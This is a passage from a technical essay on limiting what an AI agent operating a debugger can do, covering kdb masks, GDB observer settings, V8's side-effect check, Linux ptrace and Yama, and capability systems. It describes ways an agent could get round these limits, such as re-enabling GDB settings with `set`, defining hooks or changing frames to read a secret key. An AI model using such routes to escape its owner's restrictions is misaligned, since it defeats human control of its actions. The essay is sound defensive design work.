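| `set var` with any argument, and `continue` | Write to memory and resume the server | Do anything the server's account and connections allow |
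| `print` with any argument | Evaluate expressions | The same, plus anything GDB's own account allows on the host |

The second row shows that reading commands also need this kind of review. `info locals` and `up` are both harmless to the target, but together they let the agent read the key in the frame of `main`. The agent's other tools also matter, because a key is more dangerous when the agent that has it can open network connections, even through a tool unrelated to the debugger.

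### When only the request shows what is needed

All five implications assume that somebody can say what the agent needs. *The Structure of Authority* (Miller, Tulloh and Shapiro, 2005) argues that nobody can say this in advance, because a program's needs change as it runs and the adequate amount of authority becomes clear only when someone makes a request. A policy file written before the program starts must therefore either grant too much or block legitimate work. Adding rights one at a time interrupts the user with a stream of security dialogs. Debugging is an especially clear case, because only the finished diagnosis shows what was needed.

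The paper proposes granting authority at the moment of the request, through the same act that designates the object. When a person double-clicks a spreadsheet, the click identifies the file to edit and can also grant the right to edit it. Polaris, an experimental system from HP Labs, applies this to existing Windows programs. It runs each program in a separate account with almost no rights and gives the program access to a file when the user opens it, without asking an additional security question. Polaris and a related desktop called CapDesk show that the arrangement can work, but the paper doesn't measure the protection, and how to quantify it remains an open question.

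A programmer who asks an agent to explain a particular core dump has designated that dump. The harness could open it and pass it to the debugger, much as the shell opens files for `cat`, so the request would also grant access to the dump. That access would be far narrower than access to every file in the programmer's account.

However, `u` and `id` are not in the request. The agent names them later, as it works. In the paper's examples, designation can grant authority because it comes from someone who already has that authority, such as the user or a calling program, and the agent does not have it. If the agent could grant itself the key by typing `print cfg.key`, nothing inside the process or dump would be off limits to it. Asking the programmer to approve each variable would restore the restriction but bring back the dialogs. The answer in *The Structure of Authority* therefore works well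 for choosing the process or dump, but helps much less in choosing what the agent may see inside it.

Miller, Tulloh and Shapiro point out that an outsider can restrict an older program as a whole but can't make it divide its authority among its parts. Under Polaris, Excel can reach only the files its user has opened, but the macros in a spreadsheet can still do everything Excel can. Running GDB in a restricted account would similarly protect the programmer's other files, but every command and pretty-printer in GDB would still share its remaining authority. To give an agent `info args` but not `print`, the programmer needs either a setting in the debugger or a separate program that checks each command before passing it on.

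## Permission settings already built into debuggers

Some debuggers already have settings that restrict what their commands can do. kdb, the debugger inside the Linux kernel, checks whether each command is allowed just before running it. GDB can refuse an operation just before it reaches the target, whichever command led to it. V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome and Node.js, can stop evaluating an expression if the code it runs might change something. The developers of these settings weren't thinking of language models, and each setting would protect an agent's owner against different things, largely because the checks happen at different points.

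### Command groups in kdb

kdb's target is the kernel it belongs to, so the target and the host are the same machine. While someone types kdb commands, one processor runs the debugger and the others wait. Without restrictions, the person at the prompt can read or overwrite any memory in the machine.

*kdb* (Thompson, 2014) presented a series of patches, most of them by Anton Vorontsov, that let an administrator switch off groups of kdb commands. This was meant to let people diagnose failed phones, web kiosks and embedded devices without getting unrestricted access. Android couldn't use kdb on some phones whose serial debugger shared the headphone or USB socket, because "evil" audio hardware plugged into the socket might have reached the user's data. The design copies the restrictions on magic SysRq, a set of emergency keyboard shortcuts built into the kernel.

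Thompson's patch sorts the commands as follows.

| Group | Value | Main commands | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory read | 0x2 | `md`, `mdp`, `ef`, `bt` with an address | Display memory at a chosen place |
| Memory write | 0x4 | `mm` | Change memory |
| Register read | 0x8 | `rd` | Display the registers |
| Register write | 0x10 | `rm`, `go` with an address | Change registers, or resume at a chosen place |
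| Inspect | 0x20 | `bt` without an address, `ps`, `lsmod` | Display the call stack, the processes or the loaded kernel modules |
| Flow control | 0x40 | `bp`, `bc`, `ss` | Set and clear breakpoints, single-step |
| Signal | 0x80 | `kill` | Send a signal to a process |
| Reboot | 0x100 | `reboot` | Restart the machine |
| Always safe | 0x200 | `go` without an address, `help`, `dmesg`, `set` | Resume, show help or the kernel log, change kdb's own variables |

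The values are hexadecimal, and each represents one bit. To allow several groups, the administrator adds their values to make a *mask*. A mask of 1 allows every command, and a mask of 0 allows only the always-safe group. The default is 1, according to the configuration help in Android's copy of the kernel. This means kdb restricts nothing until somebody changes the mask, which is the opposite of Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe defaults.

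Some commands changed groups between revisions of the patches. The `ef` command displays the processor state saved at an address. Thompson describes it as an overly complex way to look at memory, so it went into the memory-read group.

### Working through one mask

Suppose an administrator wants to allow memory reads and inspection and nothing else. The mask is 0x2 plus 0x20, or 0x22. The check that kdb then makes for each command comes to this:

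```
granted = (mask & 0x3ff) | 0x200
if the command has no arguments:
    granted = granted | (granted << 10)
allowed = granted & (groups | 0x1)
```

Here `|` combines the 1s in two binary numbers, `&` keeps only the 1s they share, and `<<` shifts a number's digits to the left. The first line adds the always-safe group, so 0x22 becomes 0x222. The last line compares the result with the command's groups, and kdb runs the command if the two share at least one 1. The `0x1` makes a mask of 1 match every command.

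The shift lets kdb put a command in a different permission group when it is run without arguments. Plain `go` resumes the kernel where it stopped, but `go` with an address first changes the program counter, which lets the user choose what code runs next. kdb therefore lists `go` under both register write and a shifted copy of always safe, 0x80000. The shifted copy matches only when kdb has also shifted the mask, which it does only for commands run without arguments.

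| Command | Its groups | Granted | Digits in common | Result under 0x22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `md` with an address | 0x2 | 0x222 | 0x2 | Allowed |
| `go` | 0x80010 | 0x88a22 | 0x80000 | Allowed |
| `go` with an address | 0x80010 | 0x222 | None | Refused |
| `mm` with an address and a value | 0x4 | 0x222 | None | Refused |
| `bp` with an address | 0x40 | 0x222 | None | Refused |

`bt` follows the same rule. Memory read permission allows it with or without an argument, and inspect permission allows it only without one. Both forms work under 0x22 because that mask includes memory read. Under 0x20, kdb accepts plain `bt` but rejects `bt` with an address. The example server separates `bt` from `bt -full` in a similar way, but kdb's test is cruder because it checks only whether there is an argument, not what the argument is.

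Assigning each command to a permission group is enough for kdb because its arguments are simple. In the Linux kernel's *Kernel Debugger Architecture Independent Main Code*, an address argument can be a number, a symbol or one of kdb's own variables, with an optional offset. It can't contain an assignment or a function call, so `md` can only read. The same scheme would fail in GDB, where `print` accepts both and would have to belong to nearly every group.

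kdb also makes its check at a good moment. It first works out which command the user means, and only then tests the groups. The abbreviation `md1c20`, which reads twenty bytes, therefore passes or fails as `md`. A filter outside the debugger has to work out such abbreviations for itself.

The same arrangement covers macros, which are named lists of commands. kdb classes every macro as always safe, but when a macro runs, kdb passes each command inside it through the same function that checked the macro. Under 0x22, a macro containing `mm` starts normally and fails when it reaches `mm`. An early version of the patches blocked macros too strictly, and Thompson lists this among the faults that later versions fixed.

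The label "always safe" needs some qualification. `set` is in that group, but kdb refuses to change the variable `PROMPT` unless the mask includes memory read, presumably because the kernel treats the prompt's text as a formatting template, and a template can make it print values from memory. `dmesg` is available under every mask, so anyone who reaches the prompt can read the kernel's log.

The mask 0x22 also grants more access than it appears to. It allows `mdp`, which reads physical memory, where the data of every process on the machine is held. If the example server were running there, a user could read its access key from that memory. An owner who wanted to protect secrets would choose 0x20 and give up `md`. Adding memory write to any mask undoes most of the restriction, because plain `go` is always available and a user who can write to the kernel and then resume it controls the machine.

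### What lockdown takes away from kdb

Linux has a lockdown mode that stops even the administrator's account from changing the running kernel and, at a stricter level, from reading its memory. For some years kdb ignored this mode. kdb's groups could have enforced the same limits, but the default mask allowed everything. Anyone who could reach the machine's serial port could start the debugger and read or change what lockdown was supposed to protect. Some cloud providers offer such a port over the network as a console for virtual machines. The flaw is CVE-2022-21499, and the NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, lists its severity as 6.7 out of 10.

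Thompson and Brennan (2022), in *lockdown*, fixed the flaw by connecting the two mechanisms. Each time someone enters kdb, the kernel checks the lockdown state and removes the banned groups from the mask. A ban on writing removes memory write, register write and flow control. A ban on reading also removes memory read and register read. The kernel first expands a mask of 1 to the sum of all the groups, 0x3fe. Both bans together reduce it to 0x3a0, which leaves inspect, signal, reboot and always safe.

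The signal and reboot permissions stay enabled because the administrator's account can already send signals and restart the machine under lockdown. Keeping inspect is harder to justify, because `bt` and `lsmod` reveal some information about the kernel, which the stricter level is supposed to prevent. Thompson and Brennan argue that these commands are not arbitrary reads, since the user can't "choose what state is reported".

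This test is also useful for an agent's commands. It protects against someone searching memory for a secret, because a command with a fixed report can't be pointed at the secret, but it doesn't help if the report already contains it. For instance, the example server's backtrace would include the access key if the key were a string argument.

The patch restricts kgdb, kdb's companion, much more than kdb. kgdb lets GDB on another machine debug the kernel over a serial line. It had no permission mechanism for lockdown to adjust, so Thompson and Brennan disabled it entirely under lockdown. The part of the kernel that answers GDB then exits without doing anything, and the user lands in kdb if the machine has it. A user can therefore still get a backtrace from a locked-down machine through kdb, but not through GDB. Thompson and Brennan note that somebody could add permissions to kgdb later.

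kdb's masks had already addressed a small part of this gap by restricting the `kgdb` command, which hands control to GDB. The command belongs to no group, so it works only when the mask is 1, which allows every command. If it also worked under a narrower mask, a user could bypass the restrictions by switching to GDB, which doesn't check the mask.

### GDB's observer mode

kdb decides which commands may run. The settings that Shebs (2010), in *Observer mode, for real this time*, added to GDB leave every command available and restrict what the commands can do to the target. GDB's manual presents them as a way to watch a program without any chance that the debugger will disrupt it. All of them are on by default.

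| Setting | What GDB won't do when the setting is off | In observer mode |
|---|---|---|
| `may-write-registers` | Change registers, whether by an assignment or by `jump` | Off |
| `may-write-memory` | Change memory, as in `print x=4` | Off |
| `may-insert-breakpoints` | Insert breakpoints, including those GDB uses internally | Off |
| `may-insert-tracepoints` | Insert ordinary tracepoints, which record data when the target reaches them | Off |
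| `may-insert-fast-tracepoints` | Insert a quicker kind of tracepoint | Unchanged |
| `may-interrupt` | Stop the running target, even with Ctrl-C | Off |

The command `set observer on` applies all the settings in the last column at once. It also turns on non-stop mode, in which GDB can stop one thread of the target while the others keep running.

Shebs put the checks in GDB's target layer, the functions through which GDB's commands act on the target. One transfers memory, another stores registers, and others insert breakpoints or stop the target. An assignment can come from `print`, `set var` or a breakpoint's condition, but it always reaches the function that transfers memory, and GDB blocks it there, so nobody has to list the commands that can write or check expressions for assignments.

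A test in GDB's source code (Free Software Foundation, 2010) demonstrates the `may-write-memory` setting. The test sets a variable to 45 with `print x = 45` and then turns the setting off. After that, `print x = 92` fails with an error that writing to memory is not allowed, and `print x` still displays 45. The setting blocks `print` when it would write to memory but allows it when it only reads, a distinction that a rule based on command names could not make.

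On the example server, the same setting would block `set var u->name = cfg->key`, the assignment that made the server send its own key to a client. It would still allow `bt`, `info args` and `list`, which are enough to explain the crash after it happens. Full observer mode is more restrictive because it also disables breakpoints. The agent can't stop the server at the start of `handle` or use `finish`, which GDB implements with a temporary breakpoint in the caller. Turning off memory writes alone prevents the breakpoints that GDB writes into the target's code.

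According to a comment in the test file, the settings are fully functional only with targets that can run asynchronously, meaning the target keeps running while GDB accepts further commands. Shebs similarly said in 2010 that full support requires a separate agent program on the target's side that can communicate with GDB without disturbing the target. For debugging on another machine, the patch added an optional message, `QAllow`, that sends GDB's permissions to that machine.

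The test file checks that all six settings have the right values in observer mode, but it attempts a forbidden operation only for `may-write-memory`. According to a comment, tests of the others are still to be added "when a testsuite-able target becomes available". An owner relying on `may-write-registers` or `may-interrupt` would be wise to test it first on the actual target.

### A separate switch for function calls

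None of GDB's 2010 permission settings covers function calls. Philippe Waroquiers proposed one that would in 2019, called `can-call-inferior-functions` ("inferior" is GDB's word for the target). Pedro Alves reviewed the proposal on GDB's mailing list and asked for a name beginning with "may". He wanted it to match the existing settings, and he said "can" suggested what a target is able to do rather than what the user is permitted to do.

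The resulting setting, `may-call-functions`, is in the current GDB manual and is on by default. When it is off, any command that would call a function in the target fails with an error. According to the patch's change log, which Zaretskii (2019) quoted when approving the documentation, the check is in the routine that carries out the call. It therefore works like the checks in observer mode and applies whether the call comes from `call`, `print` or a breakpoint's condition.

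When GDB's setting for function calls is off, `print find_user(cfg, id)` fails before the server sends anything to the storage service. Reading an environment variable through `getenv` fails too. GDB still carries out assignments such as `print x=4`, so an owner who wants `print` only to read has to turn off memory writes and register writes as well. Observer mode should block function calls even when this newer setting allows them, because GDB has to write to the registers to make a call. The newer setting is for people who want breakpoints and assignments but not calls.

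None of GDB's settings restricts what the agent reads or protects the host. `shell`, `pipe` and expressions that run shell commands don't act on the target, so they never call the functions that check permissions. Even in observer mode, an agent that can issue any GDB command can still read and change the programmer's files.

### Stopping an expression that might have side effects

Turning off GDB's `may-call-functions` setting blocks every call the debugger would make to a function in the target, including the many functions that only compute an answer. V8 can be more selective because it runs the target itself. It translates JavaScript into bytecode, a series of simple instructions, and can examine them before carrying them out. GDB's targets are mostly machine code that the processor runs directly.

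Tools control V8's debugger by sending structured requests through the Chrome DevTools Protocol. One request, `evaluateOnCallFrame`, evaluates an expression in a chosen stack frame, much as `print` does in GDB. Its optional `throwOnSideEffect` setting makes V8 raise an error if it can't rule out a side effect (Chromium, 2017). Yang (2017) submitted the underlying V8 change for review in January 2017.

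The source code of V8 (2015) shows how the check works. V8 compiles the expression, then turns on a checking mode while the expression runs. In this mode, V8 compares the code it is about to run with three lists of permitted operations. The lists cover bytecode instructions, such as those that load a variable, add two numbers or compare them; the engine's internal routines; and JavaScript's built-in functions, such as `Object.keys` and the array method `map`. Instructions that call a function are permitted because the function's own code then has to pass the same check. V8 treats any operation that is not on a list as one that may have a side effect.

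V8's tests give some idea of how strict this setting is. With it on, V8 returns the value of `console.memory` but refuses to run `console.log`, which prints a message. In another test, from the copy of V8 in Google's Cobalt project, V8 evaluates an expression and returns 2 when the setting is off. With the setting on, an expression with a side effect produces the error "Possible side-effect in debug-evaluate".

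The word "possible" is accurate, because V8 also blocks harmless code. The Node.js user antsmartian reported in *Runtime.evaluate throws error even when there is no side effects* that version 10.5.0 wouldn't evaluate `[1,0,5].sort()`. `sort` rearranges an array in place, which counts as a change, but the expression had just created this array and nothing else could refer to it. V8's list now includes `toSorted`, which returns a sorted copy. When V8 blocks harmless code, the agent's command fails and the agent may have to try again.

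If the example server were written in JavaScript, an agent could evaluate `id` or `u === null` with the setting on, but V8 would refuse an assignment to `u.name`. The result of `findUser(cfg, id)` would depend on how the function works. A version that only searches an array in memory might well finish and return `null`, which would answer the agent's question. A version that contacts the storage service would fail when V8 reached the networking code. The check should also cover code that runs when the debugger looks up a property, since a JavaScript property can be a getter, a function that runs whenever the property is read. pdb doesn't check the equivalent code in a `__repr__` method.

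An expression that passes the check can still return a secret, because reading `cfg.key` changes nothing. It can also run for a very long time, because the list of permitted instructions includes loops, and on a live server this would keep users waiting. The protocol has a separate, experimental `timeout` setting to limit how long an expression runs.

The check applies only to requests that turn on `throwOnSideEffect`. Other requests in the protocol can change a variable (`setVariableValue`), change what a function returns (`setReturnValue`) or replace the program's source code while it runs (`setScriptSource`), and none of them has this setting. The requests that set breakpoints also lack it, even though a breakpoint's condition is an expression too. An owner would have to withhold these requests or restrict them some other way.

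### How far the settings meet the demands of capability theory

The table compares the settings with what capability theory implies for debugger commands.

| | kdb's groups | GDB's `may-` settings | V8's side-effect check |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the check happens | After kdb has identified the command | When an operation would reach the target | While V8 evaluates the expression |
| Can a grant name an object, such as `id`? | No | No | No |
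| How it treats arguments | Notices only whether there are any | Ignores them and checks their effect | Checks the code they run |
| What free-form expressions can still do | kdb doesn't accept them | Read the target and run commands on the host | Read the target and call functions that only compute |
| Who can change the setting | The administrator | Anyone who can issue `set` | Whoever sends the request |

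Settings in GDB and V8 solve much of the problem of expressions. An owner who allows `print` in GDB normally gives the user all of the target's authority. The settings limit the user to reading the target, provided the owner also restricts access to the host. The owner doesn't need to write a list of safe expressions, which would be very hard. kdb can't restrict expressions this way, but unlike GDB and V8, it separates permission to read whatever the user chooses from permission to read a fixed report.

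That separation is the most useful feature available for protecting the access key. None of the three has a setting that grants access to `u` and `id` but not `cfg.key`. GDB has no `may-read-memory`, and V8 treats the key like any other value. An owner could imitate kdb's inspect group in GDB by allowing `bt` and `info args` with no options, but would need something other than GDB's own settings to enforce that.

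Only the kernel's debugger prevents users from changing its permission setting. An administrator sets the mask when the machine starts, or writes it to a file that only the administrator's account can edit, and no kdb command can change it. GDB's settings apply to the debug session, and users can change them at the same prompt as other commands. The GDB test turns `may-write-memory` off mid-session with `set`, and an agent that can issue `set` can turn it back on. This was not a defect when the settings protected careful programmers from their own mistakes. For an agent, the harness would have to apply the settings before the model's first command and refuse `set` afterward. With V8, the harness would have to add `throwOnSideEffect` to every evaluation rather than let the model decide whether to include it.

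## How operating systems decide which program may debug another

Before GDB can print a backtrace from a live server, the operating system has to give it access to the server's process. Narrow access would help an agent's owner, because the operating system's limits would hold even if the agent changed every setting inside GDB. Linux, however, decides mainly by comparing user accounts and gives a debugger either full control of a process or none. Some capability-based systems divide access more finely, though less in practice than their designs suggest.

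### Attaching to a process on Linux

Linux debuggers work through a system call named `ptrace`. According to its manual page, *ptrace(2)*, one process uses it to control another and to examine and change that process's memory and registers. To attach to a running server, GDB gives the kernel the server's process number. The kernel then makes a series of checks:

1. It refuses unless the debugger and the target run under the same user and group.
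2. It refuses if the target has turned off an attribute called "dumpable". The program `ssh-agent`, which holds a user's login keys, does this to keep debuggers out.
3. It consults the machine's security modules, any of which can refuse. One module always runs, and it refuses if the target has administrative privileges that the debugger lacks.

A debugger that has the privilege `CAP_SYS_PTRACE`, as the administrator's account normally does, passes the first two checks and the standard module's check regardless.

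All of this depends on who is running GDB. GDB can attach to the server without being given a reference to it, so attaching is another use of ambient authority. If the agent picks the wrong process from a list, GDB attaches to it as long as it is running under the programmer's account.

*Yama*, in the Linux kernel documentation, explains why it is dangerous to let a program debug any other program run by the same user. An attacker who takes over one application, such as a chat program, can attach to the user's browser, SSH sessions or encryption-key manager and extract more credentials. Attackers have already hijacked SSH sessions this way. An agent with unrestricted use of GDB under the programmer's account can attach to the same programs.

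The account check is more useful if GDB and a test copy of the server run under an account that runs nothing else, because the agent then can't attach to the programmer's other processes. The server could instead turn off its dumpable attribute, as `ssh-agent` does, but Linux wouldn't then write a core dump for the agent to examine after a crash.

### One attachment allows both reading and writing

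Once GDB has attached, it can have the kernel read or overwrite a word of the target's memory, read or set the registers, or resume the target. The permission check at attachment covers all of these requests, and a debugger cannot request a read-only attachment. GDB itself therefore enforces the restrictions of its observer mode. If GDB sent a write request anyway, the kernel would normally carry it out.

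The kernel has separate "read" and "attach" levels of access check. According to *ptrace(2)*, the read level covers less dangerous operations, such as reading the file that lists a process's environment variables, but these can include a server's keys. The read level doesn't provide read-only debugging, and the standard security module applies the same rule to both levels.

Attaching can also affect the target before the agent issues any commands. The manual page lists a bug in which attaching makes certain system calls return early with an error. One of them is `epoll_wait`, which servers commonly use to wait for requests. A program that doesn't expect the error may misbehave, so an agent investigating an intermittent fault could cause a new one just by attaching.

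### Yama restricts who may attach

Yama is an optional Linux security module that adds restrictions to the account check. The administrator chooses one of four levels.

| Level | Who may attach to a running process | Who may start a program and debug it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any process under the same account | Anyone |
| 1 (default) | A process that started the target, directly or through others; one that the target has named; or one with `CAP_SYS_PTRACE` | Anyone |
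| 2 | Only a process with `CAP_SYS_PTRACE` | Only a process with `CAP_SYS_PTRACE` |
| 3 | Nobody | Nobody |

Level 1 suits an agent that only needs to reproduce a crash. GDB can start a test copy of the server with `run`, but `attach` fails on the programmer's browser and on the live server. The restriction applies only to operations that need attach-level access, so it doesn't protect the environment variables.

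The programmer could easily let the agent examine the live server by running GDB as the administrator or giving it `CAP_SYS_PTRACE`, but either grants far too much, because the privilege isn't tied to one target. It also lets its holder change Yama's level, unless the level is 3, which nobody can change once it is set.

A narrower solution is for the server to make a system call that allows one other process, along with that process's descendants, to attach to it. According to Linux kernel documentation, Firefox and Chromium do this for their crash handlers. This is about as specific as debugging permissions get on Linux, but somebody has to add the call to the server's code, and the permitted debugger can still write as well as read.

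Yama's levels 1 and 2 also may not protect a program whose sandbox uses a user namespace, a Linux feature that gives a group of processes its own accounts and privileges. Programs outside the namespace that run under its creator's account have every privilege inside it, including `CAP_SYS_PTRACE`, so they may be able to debug the test server if its owner puts it in such a sandbox.

### Fuchsia's process handles

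Zircon, the kernel of Google's Fuchsia operating system, uses capabilities. A debugger needs a *handle* to the target's process. Fuchsia's *Handle rights* describes a handle as representing a capability, and the handle's rights as listing the privileges the capability carries. According to Fuchsia's table of rights, a program can copy a handle with some of its rights removed, so the kernel itself supports attenuation.

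In Fuchsia, the owner of a server can't limit a debugger to reading by giving it a handle with the read right and no write right, because reading a process's memory requires both rights. The write right is needed for "historical reasons", according to the documentation for *zx_process_read_memory*.

Fuchsia separates reading memory from writing it, but only for the whole machine at once. According to Fuchsia's *zx_process_write_memory*, writing works only if someone has enabled debugging system calls when starting the machine. Without that option, a debugger with both rights can read the target's memory but not write to it. Changing a thread's registers requires the write right on a handle to that thread, according to Fuchsia's *zx_thread_write_state*, so the owner could withhold that right.

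Even this arrangement would not be strictly read-only, because the write right that the debugger needs to read memory also allows changes to the process. Fuchsia has marked that second use of the right for removal. The table lists a separate right to suspend and resume threads as "not yet implemented", but the call through which debuggers learn about crashes already requires it, according to Fuchsia's *zx_task_create_exception_channel*.

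Fuchsia's own debugger makes little use of this precision. A programmer types commands into `zxdb`, which connects to a program called `debug_agent` on the device being debugged. The configuration file for `debug_agent` gives it access to the root job (Fuchsia, 2022). A job is a group of processes and other jobs, and the root job contains every process on the machine. Fuchsia's *RFC-0178*, a design proposal, explains that debuggers use this access to detect any process as it starts, so that they can catch the one the programmer is interested in.

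Zircon gives a debugger no more rights to a process than the debugger had on the job it is watching, as a comment by Fuchsia's developers explains. But a debugger that starts with the root job can reach almost everything. A language model operating `zxdb` would be instructing a deputy with access to the whole machine, much as a user of Hardy's compiler did. Fuchsia's kernel allows a debugger to be given narrower access, but somebody would have to build or configure one that works that way.

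### A debugger for Barrelfish

Barrelfish is a research operating system, developed mainly at ETH Zurich, in which capabilities control access to all memory and hardware. Tanner's bachelor's thesis, *A Debugging Interface for Barrelfish* (2016), added support for GDB. The new debugging service needs several capabilities because no single capability covers a whole process.

One capability refers to the target's *dispatcher*, roughly Barrelfish's equivalent of a process on one processor core. This capability lets the debugger receive breakpoint notifications, read and write registers, and resume the target. Another refers to the target's page table, the record of where its memory is. The processor's breakpoint and watchpoint registers have separate capabilities.

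To read or change a variable, the debugging service gives the kernel the page-table capability and an address. The kernel returns a capability for the block of physical memory that contains the address. The service maps this block into its own memory, reads or changes the variable, and then releases the block.

Unlike Linux, the design separates access to memory from control of execution. A debugger without the dispatcher capability couldn't use the dispatcher to resume the target or change its registers. But the design doesn't separate reading from writing. The dispatcher capability covers both for registers, and the service uses the same procedure to inspect and modify memory.

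The service holds these capabilities because it starts the target, and it can't attach to a program that is already running. Tanner calls this one of the most severe limitations, since some faults are hard to reproduce. Yama's level 1 deliberately imposes much the same limitation. Tanner suggests that Barrelfish's process manager could hand out the capabilities for running programs and enforce a policy on who may debug whom, but left that policy out of the project, so the thesis doesn't show how to decide which capabilities a debugger should get.

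### CHERI and debuggers that create pointers

Operating systems normally control access to memory in pages, which are often much larger than a variable. CHERI, a processor design, works at a finer scale by giving each pointer bounds, permissions, and a hidden tag that marks it as valid. A program can narrow a pointer's bounds but can't widen them, and if it overwrites the pointer with ordinary data, the hardware clears the tag. This makes pointers capabilities, which they can't be in ordinary C.

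*CheriABI* (Davis, Watson and colleagues, 2019) describes a version of the FreeBSD operating system adapted so that C programs could use such pointers throughout. In a longer technical report, Davis and colleagues explain that when they traced a small web server handling one connection, about 90% of the capabilities covered less than a kilobyte each. On a conventional processor, any pointer could lead to any address in the process.

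These bounds limit the target's own code but not what a person or agent can read with GDB. GDB treats memory as plain addresses, and the 2019 version followed pointers without checking their tags or enforcing their bounds or permissions, so an agent could still print the access key. Enforcing the bounds would only partly help, because CheriABI doesn't put separate bounds around the members of a structure, so a pointer to the server's `cfg` also covers `cfg.key`.

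In CHERI's CheriABI, the debugger and the target are separate principals, and capabilities must not pass from one to the other. Any pointer the debugger writes into the target must derive from one the target already has or from a root capability.

Davis and colleagues considered two ways to let a debugger modify a target's pointers. The debugger could describe the new pointer and let the kernel create it from the process's overall capability, which is closer to how debuggers work now. Or it could select one of the target's existing pointers and specify changes to it, so the result could never have more rights than the original. They had not tried either, and their version of GDB couldn't modify pointers.

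Developers later had to settle the question for Morello, Arm's prototype CHERI processor. According to the Morello Project's guide to GDB, Linux on Morello by default doesn't let a debugger write capabilities through `ptrace`, because that would violate the capability model. This restriction should block `set var u->name = cfg->key`, the assignment that leaked the access key, because the assignment copies a pointer. It also stops GDB from calling functions in programs whose pointers are all capabilities, because GDB would have to set capability registers to make the call.

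To make debugging more convenient, the administrator can turn the restriction off with the setting `cheri.ptrace_forge_cap=1`. GDB can then give the target any capabilities within the part of memory reserved for ordinary programs. The guide advises enabling the setting only where weaker security is acceptable. An agent needs administrator rights to change it, unlike GDB's `may-` settings. The restriction is narrower than `may-write-memory`, though, because it covers only capabilities, not all data. Few owners could use it today. CHERI Alliance's *CHERI Roadmap for Linux* describes the Linux ports as partial and Morello as a prototype.

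### Why the kernel can't protect a single variable

When an agent types a variable's name, GDB looks up the variable's address in debug information generated by the compiler. GDB's request to the kernel contains the address but not the name.

| GDB command | What GDB asks Linux to do |
|---|---|
| `print id`, in the frame of `handle` | Read memory at certain addresses |
| `print cfg.key`, in the frame of `main` | Read memory at certain addresses |
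| `set var u->name = cfg->key` | Read memory, then write to it |
| `print find_user(cfg, id)` | Change registers, then resume the target |
| `shell ls` | Start another program, without touching the target |

A kernel that checks only whether the debugger is reading or writing can't distinguish the first two commands. Checking addresses wouldn't help much either. `id` and `cfg` are both on the server's stack, quite possibly in the same page, and GDB has to read the stack to produce a backtrace. If the kernel refused access to that page to protect the key, the agent would probably lose the evidence it needs too.

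A kernel could block the third and fourth commands without interpreting C expressions by refusing to write to memory or registers, but Linux has no such setting for an attached debugger. Linux can provide read-only access to one process's memory through a core dump, which GDB reads as a file without using `ptrace`. Ordinary file permissions are enough to stop the agent from changing the file.

Linux also allows each thread only one tracer at a time. If the owner wants one agent to inspect the live server and another to control it, the two agents can't each attach their own debugger to the same thread, so they have to share one. Tanner notes that on Barrelfish, any program with a copy of the dispatcher capability could in theory inspect the target. The thesis's own debugging service, however, handles only one session at a time.

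## Why shared session state makes permissions hard to separate

A debugger keeps state between commands, such as its breakpoints and the selected frame. All commands in a session share this state, whether they come from one agent or several. This complicates any command set, because the owner approves commands one at a time, but a command's effect depends partly on the commands that came before it.

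*Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* (2026) models a debugger with a set of states S, a set of actions A, and a rule P: S × A → S that determines the next state from the current state and the chosen action. A command set removes some actions from A, but the result of a remaining action *a* is P(*s*, *a*), which also depends on the state *s*. If the agent first takes an action *b*, the result is P(P(*s*, *b*), *a*). An owner who approves *a* without knowing *s* or *b* therefore hasn't determined what *a* will do. The paper's S covers only the states of the target, but to judge permissions, the owner also has to include the debugger's own state.

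### What the commands in a session share

| Shared state | A command that changes it | What happens to a later command |
|---|---|---|
| The target's memory | `set var u->name = cfg->key` | `continue` sends the client the key instead of a name |
| The target's stopped or running state | `next` | `info args` may show a different moment, or a different thread |
| Breakpoints | `break handle` with a condition | `continue` also evaluates the condition at each call of `handle` |
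| The selected thread and frame | `up`, from the frame of `handle` | `info locals` prints the variables of `main`, including the key |
| Debugger variables | `info breakpoints` | `x` without an address reads memory at the last breakpoint listed |
| Settings | `set input-radix 16` | `print 10` displays 16 |
| User-defined commands | A definition named `hook-backtrace` | `backtrace` runs the definition first |

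By default, GDB stops and starts all of a target's threads together, even for a single `next`. According to GDB's manual, other threads may run several statements while the current one completes a step. If the server handled each request in its own thread, an agent stepping through zoe's request would let the other requests proceed. Another thread might then reach a breakpoint first, and GDB would switch to that thread and print a message saying so. If the agent missed the message, it would mistake the arguments of somebody else's request for zoe's. On some operating systems the owner can hold the other threads still with `scheduler-locking`, but that setting is also part of the shared session.

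The selected frame determines where some commands act as well as what they print. According to GDB's *Setting Breakpoints*, `break` without an argument sets a breakpoint at the next instruction in the selected frame. With the frame of `handle` selected, the server stops when `greet` returns, but with the frame of `greet` selected, it stops the next time it reaches the current place in `greet`. The command's text is the same in both cases, so checking the text alone can't enforce a rule that limits the agent to breakpoints in certain functions.

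GDB also has variables that begin with a dollar sign and exist only inside the debugger. GDB's *Convenience Variables* suggests using one as a counter, so that each repeat of `print bar[$i++]->contents` shows the next array element. The command changes nothing in the target, but it changes what the next repeat displays. These variables are global, so any user or script in the session can overwrite them.

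The `input-radix` setting controls the base in which GDB reads numbers. After `set input-radix 16`, an address or array index typed as 10 means 16, so anyone checking the command has to know the current base. An agent could easily fail to change the setting back. According to *Numbers*, in AMD's manual for its version of GDB, `set input-radix 10` never changes the base, because GDB reads the "10" in the current base.

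User-defined commands can change what commands the owner has already approved will do. According to AMD's *User-defined Command Hooks*, GDB runs a definition named `hook-foo` before every use of the command `foo`, and one named `hook-stop` each time the target stops. If a hook fails, GDB doesn't run the command the user typed. According to an older copy of GDB's manual, commands inside a user-defined command run without confirmation prompts. A definition containing `run` could kill the attached server without the warning normally shown to a person who types `run`. kdb checks each command inside a macro, but a filter outside GDB can check only the name that the agent typed.

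GDB's permission settings protect only part of this shared state. They check only operations that reach the target, so they don't stop the agent from selecting a frame, changing a debugger variable or defining a command.

### Breakpoints as memory writes

An owner might reasonably want an agent to stop the server at `handle` without being able to change the server's memory. GDB has separate settings for these permissions, `may-insert-breakpoints` and `may-write-memory`, but its usual kind of breakpoint needs both because it writes a trap instruction into the target's code. GDB lets a user enable the first setting and disable the second, but breakpoints of this kind then fail. GDB's manual gives this as its example of a nonsensical combination.

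The failure may come late, because by default GDB writes breakpoints into the code only when the target resumes and restores the original instructions when it stops. `break handle` would therefore seem to work, and the error should appear at the next `continue`. Commands such as `next` and `finish` can also fail, because they use internal breakpoints that GDB sets. `info breakpoints` doesn't list those, so an agent that checks there might find nothing to explain the error.

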